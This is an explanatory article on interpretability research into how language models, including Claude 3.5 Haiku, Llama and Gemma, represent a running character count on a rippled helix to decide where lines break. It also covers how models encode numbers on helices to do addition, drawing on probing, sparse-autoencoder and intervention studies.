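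A circle gives a simplified version of the calculation. If the head rotates the count i forward by s characters, then

query = (cos ω(i + s), sin ω(i + s))

key = (cos ωk, sin ωk)

query · key = cos ω(i + s − k)

where k is the line width and ω sets how far one character moves the point around the circle. The dot product is largest when k − i = s. With s = 8, the head attends most strongly to the line break when eight characters remain, which happens at 42 of 50 and also at 92 of 100. One fixed pair of matrices therefore works for every line width.

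Gurnee and colleagues argue that a straight-line representation would not allow this, because a dot product of two single numbers only multiplies them. A count of 42 with a width of 50 leaves 8 characters, and a count of 30 with a width of 70 leaves 40, but both products are 2,100. This argument isn't decisive, because adding one constant coordinate fixes the problem, as in (42, 1) · (1, −50) = −8. The stronger objection is the one from the GPT-2 helix, that a line has to be very long to keep so many values distinguishable.

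A single boundary head can't distinguish every number of remaining characters. The first of the three heads that the team studied most closely produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Its output changes most between 0 and 10 remaining characters and again between 15 and 20. The second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output varies along nearly a single line, but the sum of the three outputs follows a curve with evenly spaced points, in a plane that captures 92% of the variance. The model has several such groups of about three heads, in different layers.

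### Checking whether the word fits

About a third of the way through the model, features for the approaching margin become active regardless of the next word. The model accounts for the next word's length later. The most influential feature in the aluminum graph is a late one that is active when the next word would overrun the line. It makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Its two largest inputs are a feature for the approaching margin and a feature that promotes "aluminum". Other features suppress the line break when the next word just fits.

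To see how these features could arise, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations about 90% of the way through the model for each number of remaining characters and each length of the next token. The model represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and their curves bend only moderately for values from 1 to 15.

Perpendicular subspaces make the comparison easy. In an idealised version, r remaining characters and a next word of length n give the point (r, n). The word fits if r − n is at least 0, so a straight boundary separates continuing the line from breaking it. "Aluminum" and its full stop give (8, 10), and 8 − 10 = −2, so the line breaks. "Tin" with its space gives (8, 4), so the line continues. If both quantities were added along the same direction, (8, 10) and (10, 8) would both give 18, and no boundary could separate them.

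In the model, the boundary between places where the line should break and places where it shouldn't is a plane in three dimensions. The team took the plane from the averages and tested it on real text, where it reached an AUC of 0.91. Given a random place of each kind, the plane ranks them correctly 91% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of the errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and some come from the model's wrong predictions of the next word.

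The plane is probably only part of the mechanism. It treats the next token as the whole next word, and Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model handles words that span several tokens, or several plausible next words of different lengths. They did rule out that the model simply moves the probability of every word that is too long onto the line break. When they removed the line breaks from a prompt and compared the next-token predictions with the originals, the probabilities differed more than that mechanism would allow.

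### Why the curve ripples

Storing the count on a helix-like curve in six dimensions is a compromise between resolution and space. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would make them easy to tell apart, but it would take 150 dimensions and leave little room for anything else. Using a single dimension would save space but make neighbouring counts hard to distinguish.

The compromise is easy to calculate for the twelve hours of a clock. Suppose each hour should have a similarity of 0.5 to its two neighbours and 0 to all the others. Twelve dimensions can achieve this exactly. With fewer dimensions, the standard way to get the best approximation is to compute the eigenvectors of the table of similarities and keep those with the largest eigenvalues. The table below compares the similarities between hours in five dimensions with those on the plain circle.

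| Hours apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (twelve dimensions) | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best fit in five dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Plain circle (two dimensions) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1 |

Neighbouring hours are easier to separate in five dimensions than on the circle, with a similarity of 0.77 instead of 0.87, but distant hours are no longer unrelated. The similarity falls below zero at three hours and rises above zero again at five. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in the model's character count and call it ringing, after a similar effect in signal processing. A probe for one count responds most strongly to that count, progressively less to counts further away, and then somewhat more again at still greater distances.

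The shape follows from the same calculation. One of the five dimensions has the same value for every hour. The other four form two planes, and over a full cycle of hours the point goes round once in the first plane and twice in the second. Seen in three dimensions, this path looks like a loop with waves, which are the ripples. With more dimensions, the curve can also include faster waves, which separate neighbouring hours better.

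Ripples can arise without this exact formula. In a simulation, Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. But a boundary head needs a linear operation that slides the whole curve along itself, which the wave version allows and a generic rippled curve does not. For example, rotating the first plane by 90° and the second by 180° moves every hour forward by three. The model's curve is close to the wave version. Waves capture at most 10 percentage points less of its variance than PCA, which captures the most possible for a given number of dimensions. Part of the gap exists because the waves are evenly spaced, whereas the model's precision declines along the line.

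### Curves from the statistics of language

This explanation starts from what would be useful to the model. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the text that models learn from. They noticed that how often two months appear near each other in text depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. April and June are related in about the same way as September and November. As a formula,

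P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(distance between i and j)

where P(i) is how common word i is, P(i, j) is how often the two words appear near each other, and C is a function that depends only on distance.

Karkada and colleagues worked out what this implies for word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from such co-occurrences alone. An earlier result shows that the principal components of these vectors are the leading eigenvectors of a table of co-occurrences. If the entries depend only on distance and the sequence wraps around, as months do, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines. The vector for a month at position x, where x runs from −1 to 1 over the year, is then

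(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

up to a common scale. If the association between words fades exponentially with distance, the sizes of the waves are

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + (πnσ)²))

where σ says how slowly the association fades. For σ = 1, the first three sizes are about 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. The slowest wave is the largest, and it produces the circle. The faster and smaller waves produce the ripples. Years don't wrap around, so they get an open curve, with slightly different frequencies.

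The mathematics is the same as in the clock example, where the leading eigenvectors of a table of similarities also gave the curve. Gurnee and colleagues chose similarities that would help a model tell values apart, while Karkada and colleagues derived theirs from the statistics of text. Karkada and colleagues' account also explains why linear probes do so well on curved representations. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and for a one-dimensional quantity, the bound they prove on the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of components the probe can use.

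The predicted shapes matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of large language models. Even after the researchers deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia table, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words carry the same information, because "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order.

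The theory fits the character count less well than months. Its proofs cover word embeddings, but no word in the text stands for "42 characters into the line", so the model has to compute that value from the preceding tokens. Real curves also depart from the symmetry the theory assumes. The count becomes less precise further along the line, and Modell and colleagues found that GPT-2 spaces recent years further apart than earlier ones. The usefulness argument therefore seems to explain the character count better, while the statistical one is more convincing for months and years.

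### The same curve in open-weight models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) has since looked for the character count in models with public parameters, repeating the probing and PCA on text wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives each model's accuracy at predicting line breaks, the layer where a linear probe predicted the count best, the probe's R² at that layer, and the share of variance in the first three principal components.

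| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer | Probe R² | First three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Pythia 160M | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

The largest GPT-2 has almost four times as many parameters as Pythia 410M but predicts less than a third as many line breaks, so size clearly isn't the main factor. T-Tech suggests that the models' training data contained different amounts of wrapped text. The probe does slightly better on the smaller of the two Pythia models, even though that model predicts far fewer line breaks, which shows how little a probe can reveal about whether a model uses the information the probe finds.

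In the stronger models, the averages follow a smooth helix. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, it makes one turn about every 155 characters, close to the line width in the test. The count is easiest to read at layer 3 or later in every model, which is later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar helix at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, and removing it made the model's line breaks much less accurate.

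These studies cover the count but not the comparison with the line width. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found heads in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct that closely resemble the boundary heads. They asked the model for sentences of a set number of words, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three heads in layer 18 attend to the requested length, and their outputs peak at different distances from the end of the sentence.

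The same heads are active when the model must infer a length, for instance from two earlier strings of random characters. Their keys, which hold the target length, lie along one curve, and their queries, which hold the current position, lie along another. The curves are aligned so that a query matches a key best when the current position equals the target length. This shows that a different company's model uses the same arrangement for a different task, though it is not an independent replication, because Gurnee and Ameisen also led the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

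### Ten features or one curve

In the aluminum prompt, a count of 42 has two equally valid descriptions: a set of active features, out of ten, each with a certain strength, or a single position on the curve. A boundary head's computation can likewise be described as a long list of interactions between count features and width features, or as one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues say that stopping at the list adds a "complexity tax", because the list is true but needlessly complicated.

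The researchers still needed the features to find the curve. They began with probes and patching alone and made little progress, because they did not yet distinguish the character count from the line width or expect the width to be stored only at line breaks. From the features, they learned which quantities to measure, and could then average the activations by character count and see the curve.

Whether this works in general depends on how well a sparse dictionary represents curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes.

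- In **capture**, a small fixed group of features is active at every point of the curve. The group has no more features than the curve's subspace has dimensions, and their strengths act as coordinates.
- In **shattering**, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, and features for different stretches are almost never active together.
- In **dilution**, many redundant features cover overlapping stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

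Capture would be the most convenient for researchers, but on artificial data with known shapes, it happened only when about the right number of features could be active at once. The autoencoder shattered the shapes when too few could be active and diluted them when too many could.

The team then trained autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on quantities such as temperature, years and weekdays. For each curve, they kept adding the most helpful features and measured how much of the curve those features could rebuild. The score kept rising well past the number of dimensions the curve needed, which is a sign of dilution. Some of the features for years covered a decade, while others were active for years with the same last digit. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account from the company where most of the team works, gives the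 example of temperature, where a feature for cold weather is active at one end of the curve and a feature for extreme heat at the other. Neither feature on its own shows that the two belong together.

The representation of the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks tidier than this. Ten features represent a curve in six dimensions. Each covers one continuous stretch, and only two or three are active at a time. Dictionaries of different sizes also divided the curve in nearly the same way. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line, where the count is always near zero, gives the features a fixed starting point. They still found some redundancy: three features cover roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters but respond differently to the width of the line. Bhalla and colleagues did not test the character count, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but the result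 may be tidy partly because the character count is an unusually clean quantity.

Dilution makes it hard to find a curve without knowing what it represents. Engels and colleagues grouped GPT-2 features that point in similar directions. In a small test on colours, weekdays and temperature, this approach did not recover the right groups. Grouping features by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other worked better, and also revealed a curve that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still consider this a workaround. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), a study of image representations, takes a more direct approach, using a dictionary built from small blocks of directions instead of single directions. It reports that the concepts it recovers usually have two to four dimensions.

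A single feature covers only one stretch of a curve, so strengthening it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. Bhalla and colleagues think this is one reason steering with individual features so often fails. To change a count from 42 to 30, a researcher has to change the activation's whole position within the subspace.

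## Changing the character count inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most of the evidence for how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines comes from observing which features are active, where the averages lie, and which tokens the attention heads attend to. Gurnee and colleagues also tested the account by intervening. They deleted the character count and the number of characters remaining, replaced them with false values, and finally changed the prompt's text instead of the activations.

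### Deleting the count

At a single early layer, the team zeroed the activation's projection onto the top k principal components of the count averages. For comparison, they also deleted k random directions. They measured the effect of both edits on the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Deleting the count directions had a large effect on the loss only at line breaks.

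Losing the count should raise the loss much more at line breaks than at other tokens, as it did here. Tokens average about 4.5 characters, so a 50-character line holds about eleven tokens and then a break. A predictor with perfect information about the coming words but none about how full the line is can do no better than give a line break a probability of 1/12 every time. Its loss is then −ln(1/12) ≈ 2.5 at a break and −ln(11/12) ≈ 0.09 at any other token, so the loss from the missing count is almost thirty times as large at breaks. Damage to the model's general ability to predict words would have raised the loss on the other eleven tokens too.

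The small effect on ordinary words also partly addresses the team's caveat that directions found by PCA may hold other features. If the deleted directions had also held the sentence's grammar, for example, ordinary words would have become harder to predict. But a deletion can't identify which measure of position the subspace holds, because the numbers of characters, tokens and words since the last line break all rise together in prose, and losing any of them could make a model break its lines badly.

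### Writing in a false count

The next experiment used mean substitution to replace the true count at the end of the aluminum prompt, 42 characters, with a count c of the team's choice:

a_patched = a_original − μ_original + μ_c

Each μ is an average over all tokens in the dataset with that count, and the team repeated the substitution for a range of values of c.

Gurnee and colleagues edited both of the last two tokens, "also" and "called", because the attribution graph has position features on both and an edit to only one might well have failed. They gave "also" a count six characters lower than "called". (The real gap is seven if the space belongs to "called", but one character is well below the typical error in the count.) They also made the edit at three adjacent early layers. Heads in the early layers keep adding information about token lengths, and would presumably have moved the count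 back towards 42 after an edit at only one layer.

If the model uses the false count c as the team describes, its prediction should switch once c exceeds 40. "Aluminum" needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so above that count it no longer fits on a 50-character line.

| Substituted count | Characters left of 50 | Does the word fit? | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | Yes | "aluminum" |
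| 36 | 14 | Yes | "aluminum" |
| 40 | 10 | Exactly | "aluminum" |
| 41 | 9 | Only without the full stop | Line break, narrowly |
| 42 (true count) | 8 | No | Line break |
| 48 | 2 | No | Line break |

The earlier lines of the prompt only narrow the limit to 49 to 52 characters, so the highest count that leaves enough room could be from 39 to 42.

The switch should also be gradual, because the model's count is imprecise. Suppose the model's count is normally distributed around c, and the model breaks the line whenever that count exceeds 40. The unedited model gives the line break a probability of 0.79 at a count of 42. If the remaining uncertainty came entirely from the count, the standard deviation would be about 2.5 characters, and the probability of a break would rise from 2% at a substituted count of 35 to 98% at 45. These figures are rough, since some of the uncertainty must be about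 the next word and the limit.

The team plotted the outcome against the substituted counts but did not state in words where the prediction switches. They concluded that an edit in six dimensions is enough to change the model's line-breaking behaviour. The unedited model already favours a line break, so a change must mean that the edited model stops favouring one at some counts. This should, by the arithmetic, happen at counts of about 40 and below.

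A curve over many counts is better evidence than a single successful swap. Counts of 36 and 48 are both six characters from the true count of 42, and the edits that produce them use the same formula at the same layers and tokens. Both edits should weaken the line break if they merely disrupt the model, but only the edit to 36 should if they change the count. This comparison partly makes up for the lack of a random control like the one in the deletion experiment.

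Setting the count well above 50 on a 50-character line would help distinguish two versions of the mechanism. If the model breaks the line whenever the next word doesn't fit, it should still do so at a count of 60. But the boundary heads respond most strongly when the width is slightly larger than the count, so if the break depends on that response, its probability could fall again once the count passes 50.

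### How far the substitution goes

The team made the substitution once with the whole average vectors and once with only their six-dimensional part. The smaller edit works, which is useful to know, but this isn't a severe test because the six directions hold 95% of the variance among the averages, so the two edits are nearly the same vector in most cases. Changing only the part that holds the other 5% would have been more informative, because that part probably includes the finest ripples in the curve, and the edit would show whether the model uses them.

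The averages also carry some information about line width. The team wrapped its texts at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so a token at character 100 can only come from a line at least that wide, while a token at character 10 can come from any line. The average for a low count therefore includes narrower lines than the average for a high count. Some of the model's count features respond to line width, so the substitution may have slightly changed the width the model represents. That would have worked against the expected result, because a narrower line makes a break more likely, while a lower count should make it less likely.

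A bigger limitation is that the experiment used only one prompt. The averages came from many texts, but the team inserted them only into the passage about aluminum, with one line width and one next word. The deletion experiment used a varied dataset, so it supports the general claim that the model needs this subspace to break lines, but the evidence that the model responds to each particular count comes from this one prompt. Repeating the substitution at other line widths would be an easy check, since the count at which the switch happens should move with the margin, for example to about 60 on a 70-character line.

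The team didn't compare the substitution with a straight-line edit. Each swap replaced one average with another, so the edited activation always ended near a point on the curve. The team could also have set the activation halfway between the averages for 20 and 60. If the count lay along a straight line with even spacing, that halfway point would act as a count of 40. If the representation were strongly curved, the point would lie off the curve and might not act as any count. The team could also have pushed the activation along the linear probe's direction. Without either comparison, the experiment shows that the points on the curve work as counts, but not that the model depends on the curvature between them.

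### Changing the characters remaining

The same two tests were also applied to the number of characters remaining, after the boundary heads have compared the count with the line width. Again, deleting the two-dimensional subspace that holds this number had a large effect only when the next token was a line break.

For the substitution, the team edited only the last token of the aluminum prompt. It subtracted the average activation for the true number of characters remaining, 8, and added the average for another number. The expected switch is simpler here because the model no longer has to compare anything with the width. "Aluminum" and its full stop should fit if the substituted number is 10 or more. The team reports that it could raise or lower the line-break prediction this way, and again shows the result as a curve.

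Together, the two substitutions support the order of the steps but not every link between them. Gurnee and colleagues changed the count and the characters remaining in separate experiments. A combined experiment could set the count to 30, which should make the model write "aluminum", and then restore the characters remaining to 8. If the count affects the prediction only through the characters remaining, the line break should come back. If the line break doesn't come back, the model must also use the count in some other way.

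The researchers didn't change the line width that the model stores at the previous line break. Raising the width from 50 to 60 should have the same effect as lowering the count from 42 to 32, because either change leaves 18 characters on the line. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only evidence for how the line width enters the comparison comes from the attention heads' weights and attention patterns.

### The "@@" illusion

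The last test required no access to activations. The team looked at the counting heads in other kinds of text and found that some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend instead to the characters "@@". These characters appear in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. A typical line begins with line numbers between a pair of "@@" markers, followed by a piece of the code. The length of the code is easier to judge if the count starts after the marker, so the heads' behaviour makes sense in diffs.

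The team inserted "@@", which makes no sense in a passage about metals, into the aluminum prompt while keeping the line length the same. As they had predicted, the heads' attention shifted partly from the line break to the marker, and the model became worse at predicting a line break.

Strange characters in the middle of a sentence could disturb a model for many reasons, so the team tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Half of the pairs repeated one character, and these were no more disruptive than the mixed ones. Most pairs had a moderate effect on the line break's starting probability of 0.79, and it usually remained the most likely next token. A few pairs had a much larger effect. The team lists seven, including ">>", "}}", "||" and "@@" itself, and most of them look like code or delimiters.

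The team picked "@@" because of what the heads did with it in git diffs, before testing its effect on the aluminum prompt. If seven of the 180 pairs are highly disruptive, a pair chosen at random would have been one of them about 4% of the time. A random pair of code symbols would have had a better chance, but the team still correctly predicted the model's behaviour from a claim about its attention heads.

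Pairs that drew more attention away from the line break also tended to lower its probability more. This correlation is consistent with the error coming from distracted counting heads but doesn't prove it, because code symbols could also make the text look less like prose with a fixed width. To separate the two effects, researchers could leave "@@" in the prompt but block the counting heads from attending to it. If the distraction causes the error, the line break's probability should recover.

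The illusion also worked when the team asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter. The model tended to treat a line containing "@@" as if it began at the marker. When the text after the marker was longer than the other line, the model correctly chose the other line, and the order of the options made no difference.

Those answers make the result on the aluminum prompt slightly puzzling. If "@@" makes an earlier line appear shorter, the limit should also appear lower, and "aluminum" should fit less well. If the model followed a simple rule about whether the word fits, it should then predict a line break with more confidence, but it predicted one with less. The boundary heads may explain this, because if the apparent width falls below 42, it is no longer slightly larger than the count, and their signal for an approaching margin disappears. Divided attention could also make the width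 estimate less precise. The attention patterns are compatible with both explanations.

### Why the first attempts failed

The team ran all of these interventions after they had a detailed hypothesis. Their first attempt used only probes and patching, and it made little progress because they had no features to guide the search. Some of the probes targeted a mixture of the current token's position and the line width, and the first ones looked for a single straight direction. A patch based on the wrong quantity or the wrong token can have no effect even if the model does count characters, so the team couldn't tell from a failed patch which assumption was wrong.

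An earlier informal experiment on Pythia 70M had a similar problem. The model can predict some line breaks in text of fixed width, and a researcher found a direction in its token vectors that tracks the number of characters in each token. Deleting that direction or adding more of it had little or no effect on the model's line breaks, possibly because the model stores token length in several directions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average vectors for different token lengths lie roughly on a circle, and deleting one of the circle's two directions would still leave the other.

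Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed related to line breaks, but the text samples that activated them didn't show how they differed. The researchers could distinguish the features only after measuring their activity on text wrapped at known widths. T-Tech had the same problem in open-weight models, where automatically generated descriptions of features often sounded plausible but left out their role in tracking position.

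### Looking for the count in open-weight models

T-Tech's reproduction, published in February 2026, used 1,000 web documents and models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Some models combine a line break with other characters in a single token, so T-Tech counted any token that contains a line break.

The GPT-2 models are less accurate than the stronger models and also give line breaks a lower probability at places where a line should end. They average 5% to 10%, compared with 39% in Pythia 410M, 55% in Qwen3 8B and 58% in Gemma 2 9B. GPT-2 is therefore a poor subject for repeating the interventions, because it has little line-breaking behaviour to change.

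A linear probe recovers the count best at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, with an R² of 0.79. The best probe on Gemma 3 4B reaches only 0.49, at layer 18, even though Gemma 3 models predict 64% to 75% of line breaks correctly. Either these models represent the count in a way that a linear probe recovers poorly, or they rely more on something else.

T-Tech also searched public sparse dictionaries for features whose activity changes with position. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B peaks around 62 characters, and one in Gemma 2 9B peaks around 69. The peaks of the top 20 features in each dictionary cover nearly the whole line. When the researchers kept only the part of the activations that these features span, they recovered almost the same curve in Llama and Gemma 2, but a less accurate one in GPT-2.

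The reported period and direction of the helix deserve less weight. PCA tends to describe any smooth curve with slow waves that fit the range of values it is given, so the period of about 155 characters may reflect the 150-character lines in the test more than the models. Todd and colleagues found support for this when they extended the range to 300 characters in Llama 3.1 8B. The curve didn't make a second turn in the same three dimensions, and an ideal helix explained 18% of the variance, down from 69%. PCA can also flip any axis without changing the fit, and flipping one axis reverses the direction of the turn. T-Tech's finding that the helix turns one way in Llama and Qwen and the other way in Gemma 2 may therefore not reflect a difference between the models.

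T-Tech calls its probing "correlational rather than causal". The reproduction shows that the character count is available in a similar shape in many models, but it does not show that any of them use it.

### Deleting and repairing the count in Llama

In November 2026, Todd and colleagues followed with a causal test in an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. They deleted the three main count directions at layer 5 and measured how far the model's predicted line breaks were from the correct width. On text wrapped at 150 characters, the average error rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Deleting three random directions had no effect. Replacing the deleted part with its average instead of zero gave nearly the same result, so the unnatural value of zero doesn't explain the increase.

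This experiment repeats the deletion test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a clearer measure. The team also deleted a second set of three directions, which they had found by training probes to read the count and its sine and cosine. These directions describe an almost ideal helix, but deleting them had little effect until lines were wider than 150 characters. A model can therefore rely much more on one subspace than another even when both contain the count.

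Todd and colleagues then tried to improve the model by repairing the curve. They trained a small addition to the weights of layers 0 to 5 solely to move the average activations for each count towards an ideal shape, without scoring the model's line breaks. They tested the results on widths of up to 300 characters and compared several target shapes.

| What the training aimed for | Average error in characters |
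|---|---|
| No training | 13.5 |
| Correct next tokens (ordinary training) | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix, in the probes' directions | 7.3 |
| The correct count, read by one linear probe | 7.9 |
| Evenly spaced points on a straight line | 8.4 |
| Ideal helix, in three random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix, in the three main PCA directions | 13.2 |

Training the representation alone almost halved the error. But the helix beat the straight targets by only about one character, so most of the benefit seems to come from a more accurate count, whatever its shape. Almost half of the improvement also appeared when the team imposed the helix in random directions. Training an ideal helix was least useful in the PCA directions, where deletion did the most harm, so the subspace a model needs is evidently not always the best one in which to correct it.

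The researchers also copied just the repaired helix from the trained model into the original model, token by token, and the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Copying the complete activation at layer 5 reproduced the full improvement, to 7.3, and copying the 1,024 directions in which the two models differed most reduced the error to 9.3. So the training improved the count in three dimensions but also changed much else, and those other changes account for most of the improvement in line breaks.

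Unlike the substitution on Claude 3.5 Haiku, none of these edits replaced one count with another to test whether 42 can be made to act as 30. Deleting the count showed that Llama depends on those directions, and the copying experiment replaced an imprecise version of the true count with a cleaner one.

### Swapping the target length

Dunefsky and colleagues made a swap of this kind in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, but they changed the target length instead of the running count. Their prompts contained two strings of random characters of equal length (30, 40 or 50 characters), followed by a third. Without an intervention, the model predicts that the third string will be about as long as the first two. They replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from another prompt, whose strings were 10 to 24 characters long.

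The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as if it had read the short strings. The researchers repeated this five times for each of the 45 combinations of lengths, so the test covers far more cases than the single prompt about aluminum. The closing mark of a string plays the same role as the line break in wrapped text, so this experiment is close to the missing one, in which a false line width would be substituted.

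A related experiment used requests for sentences of a set number of words. The team replaced the activation at "-word" in a request such as "Write a 10-word sentence" with one from a request for a shorter sentence. From about layer 4 to layer 18, this made the required final word much more likely at the shorter length. After layer 18, the effect almost disappeared because the heads in that layer had already read the target length.

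In both experiments, the researchers replaced the whole activation, not just the part in a small subspace. This identifies the tokens and layers that hold the target length, but it also carries over any other information at those tokens. The evidence that Llama stores the length on a curve, and that this curve matches the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, still comes from plots and similarity scores. A closer replication would change only the position on the curve, for both the running count and the target length.

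## Addition on a number helix

A number written in a prompt is easier to edit than a running character count, because researchers know which token holds it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (February 2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's activation with the matching point on a fitted curve and measured how strongly the model then favoured the new sum. They tested three open-weight models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. All three encode each of these numbers as a single token. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

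### Adding numbers as angles

The idea that a network might add numbers as angles comes from work on much smaller models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer trained only on modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number. For this network the number was 113, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13. The network represented each number as an angle on a circle and added the angles, so the sums wrapped around without a separate step.

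With a single circle, the correct answer is hard to distinguish from its neighbours. If the network scores each candidate by the cosine of its angle from the correct answer, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours on a circle of 113 numbers score 0.998. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains that the network avoids this problem by using several circles, each with a different step size. On a circle where adding 1 moves 20/113 of the way around, for example, the neighbours score only 0.44.

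In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found circles in a language model trained to add, even though ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of numbers up to 260, which it learned almost perfectly, and split the outputs of its attention layers and MLPs into waves over the possible answers. They then deleted either the slow waves, with periods longer than about 10, or the fast ones.

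| Accuracy after deleting waves from | Slow waves deleted | Fast waves deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing slow waves from the MLPs made the model miss by 10, 50 or 100, though it still got the last digit right. Removing fast waves from the attention outputs instead produced errors of less than 6. The slow waves therefore set the approximate size of the answer, and the fast ones determine the exact number.

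The model seems to learn these waves during pretraining on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 model on addition from scratch, it reached only 54% accuracy, but it reached 100% when they gave it fixed, pretrained vectors for number tokens.

### The formula for the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the circles with a straight line. They wrote the activation for a number a as

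h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100))

B(a) contains nine numbers: a itself, and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C maps them into the model's activation space, which has 4,096 dimensions in GPT-J. The resulting curve goes round four circles at once, one for each period, while also moving along a line. With only one period, it would be an ordinary helix.

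For the number 37, the coordinates are:

- 37 on the line;
- (−1, 0) on the circle with period 2, because 37 is odd;
- (−0.81, 0.59) on the circle with period 5, at 144°;
- (−0.31, −0.95) on the circle with period 10, at 252°;
- (−0.68, 0.73) on the circle with period 100, at 133.2°.

The numbers 37 and 47 have the same coordinates on the first three circles. The numbers 37 and 38 are close together on the line and the last circle but on opposite sides of the first circle. So the curve places a number near others of similar size and near others with the same last digit.

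The researchers chose the periods partly from data and partly by judgment. A Fourier analysis of GPT-J's activations after layer 0, for the numbers 0 to 360, showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The peak at 2 disappeared when they included 361, although their later experiments support that period. They also chose a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10. They used only numbers below 100 because the main straight-line component jumps at 100, as if GPT-J stored three-digit numbers differently.

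To find C, they reduced the activations to 100 dimensions with PCA, fitted the nine terms by linear regression, and mapped the result back to the full space.

### Replacing a number with its fitted point

Suppose a model is given 52 + 28 and researchers want it to treat 52 as 37. They replace the activation at the token "52" with C · B(37) and measure how much the logit of the new sum, 65, rises. (A logit is the raw score for a possible next token, before the model turns the scores into probabilities.) Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged this rise over 100 pairs of prompts at each layer. The replacement activation is computed from only nine numbers, so it loses any information in the original that the formula leaves out.

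They compared the helix with three other simplifications and with the real activation from a prompt containing the new number. These are the results for GPT-J at each method's best layer.

| What replaced the activation | Rise in the new sum's logit |
|---|---|
| Real activation for the new number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine PCA components of the real activation | 6.13 |
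| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix achieves 86% of the full effect, compared with 73% for PCA with the same number of dimensions. Some of the variation that PCA captures evidently has little to do with addition. Leaving out the line reduces the helix's effect by only about 5%, so most of what GPT-J uses here is on the circles.

Several checks make it unlikely that the formula is just flexible enough to fit anything. The helix still beat PCA when the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect. Deleting the helix's directions from the real activation did about as much damage as deleting the whole activation.

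The helix and the circles also beat the baselines in Pythia and Llama for most numbers of terms. These results cover the activation of the number in the prompt, where the three models look similar. The models differ more at the last token, where they produce their answers.

A rise of 7.21 in the new sum's logit makes that sum about 1,350 times as likely relative to any answer whose logit stays the same, but it doesn't show how often the new sum had the highest logit. Interchange intervention accuracy would have measured this directly.

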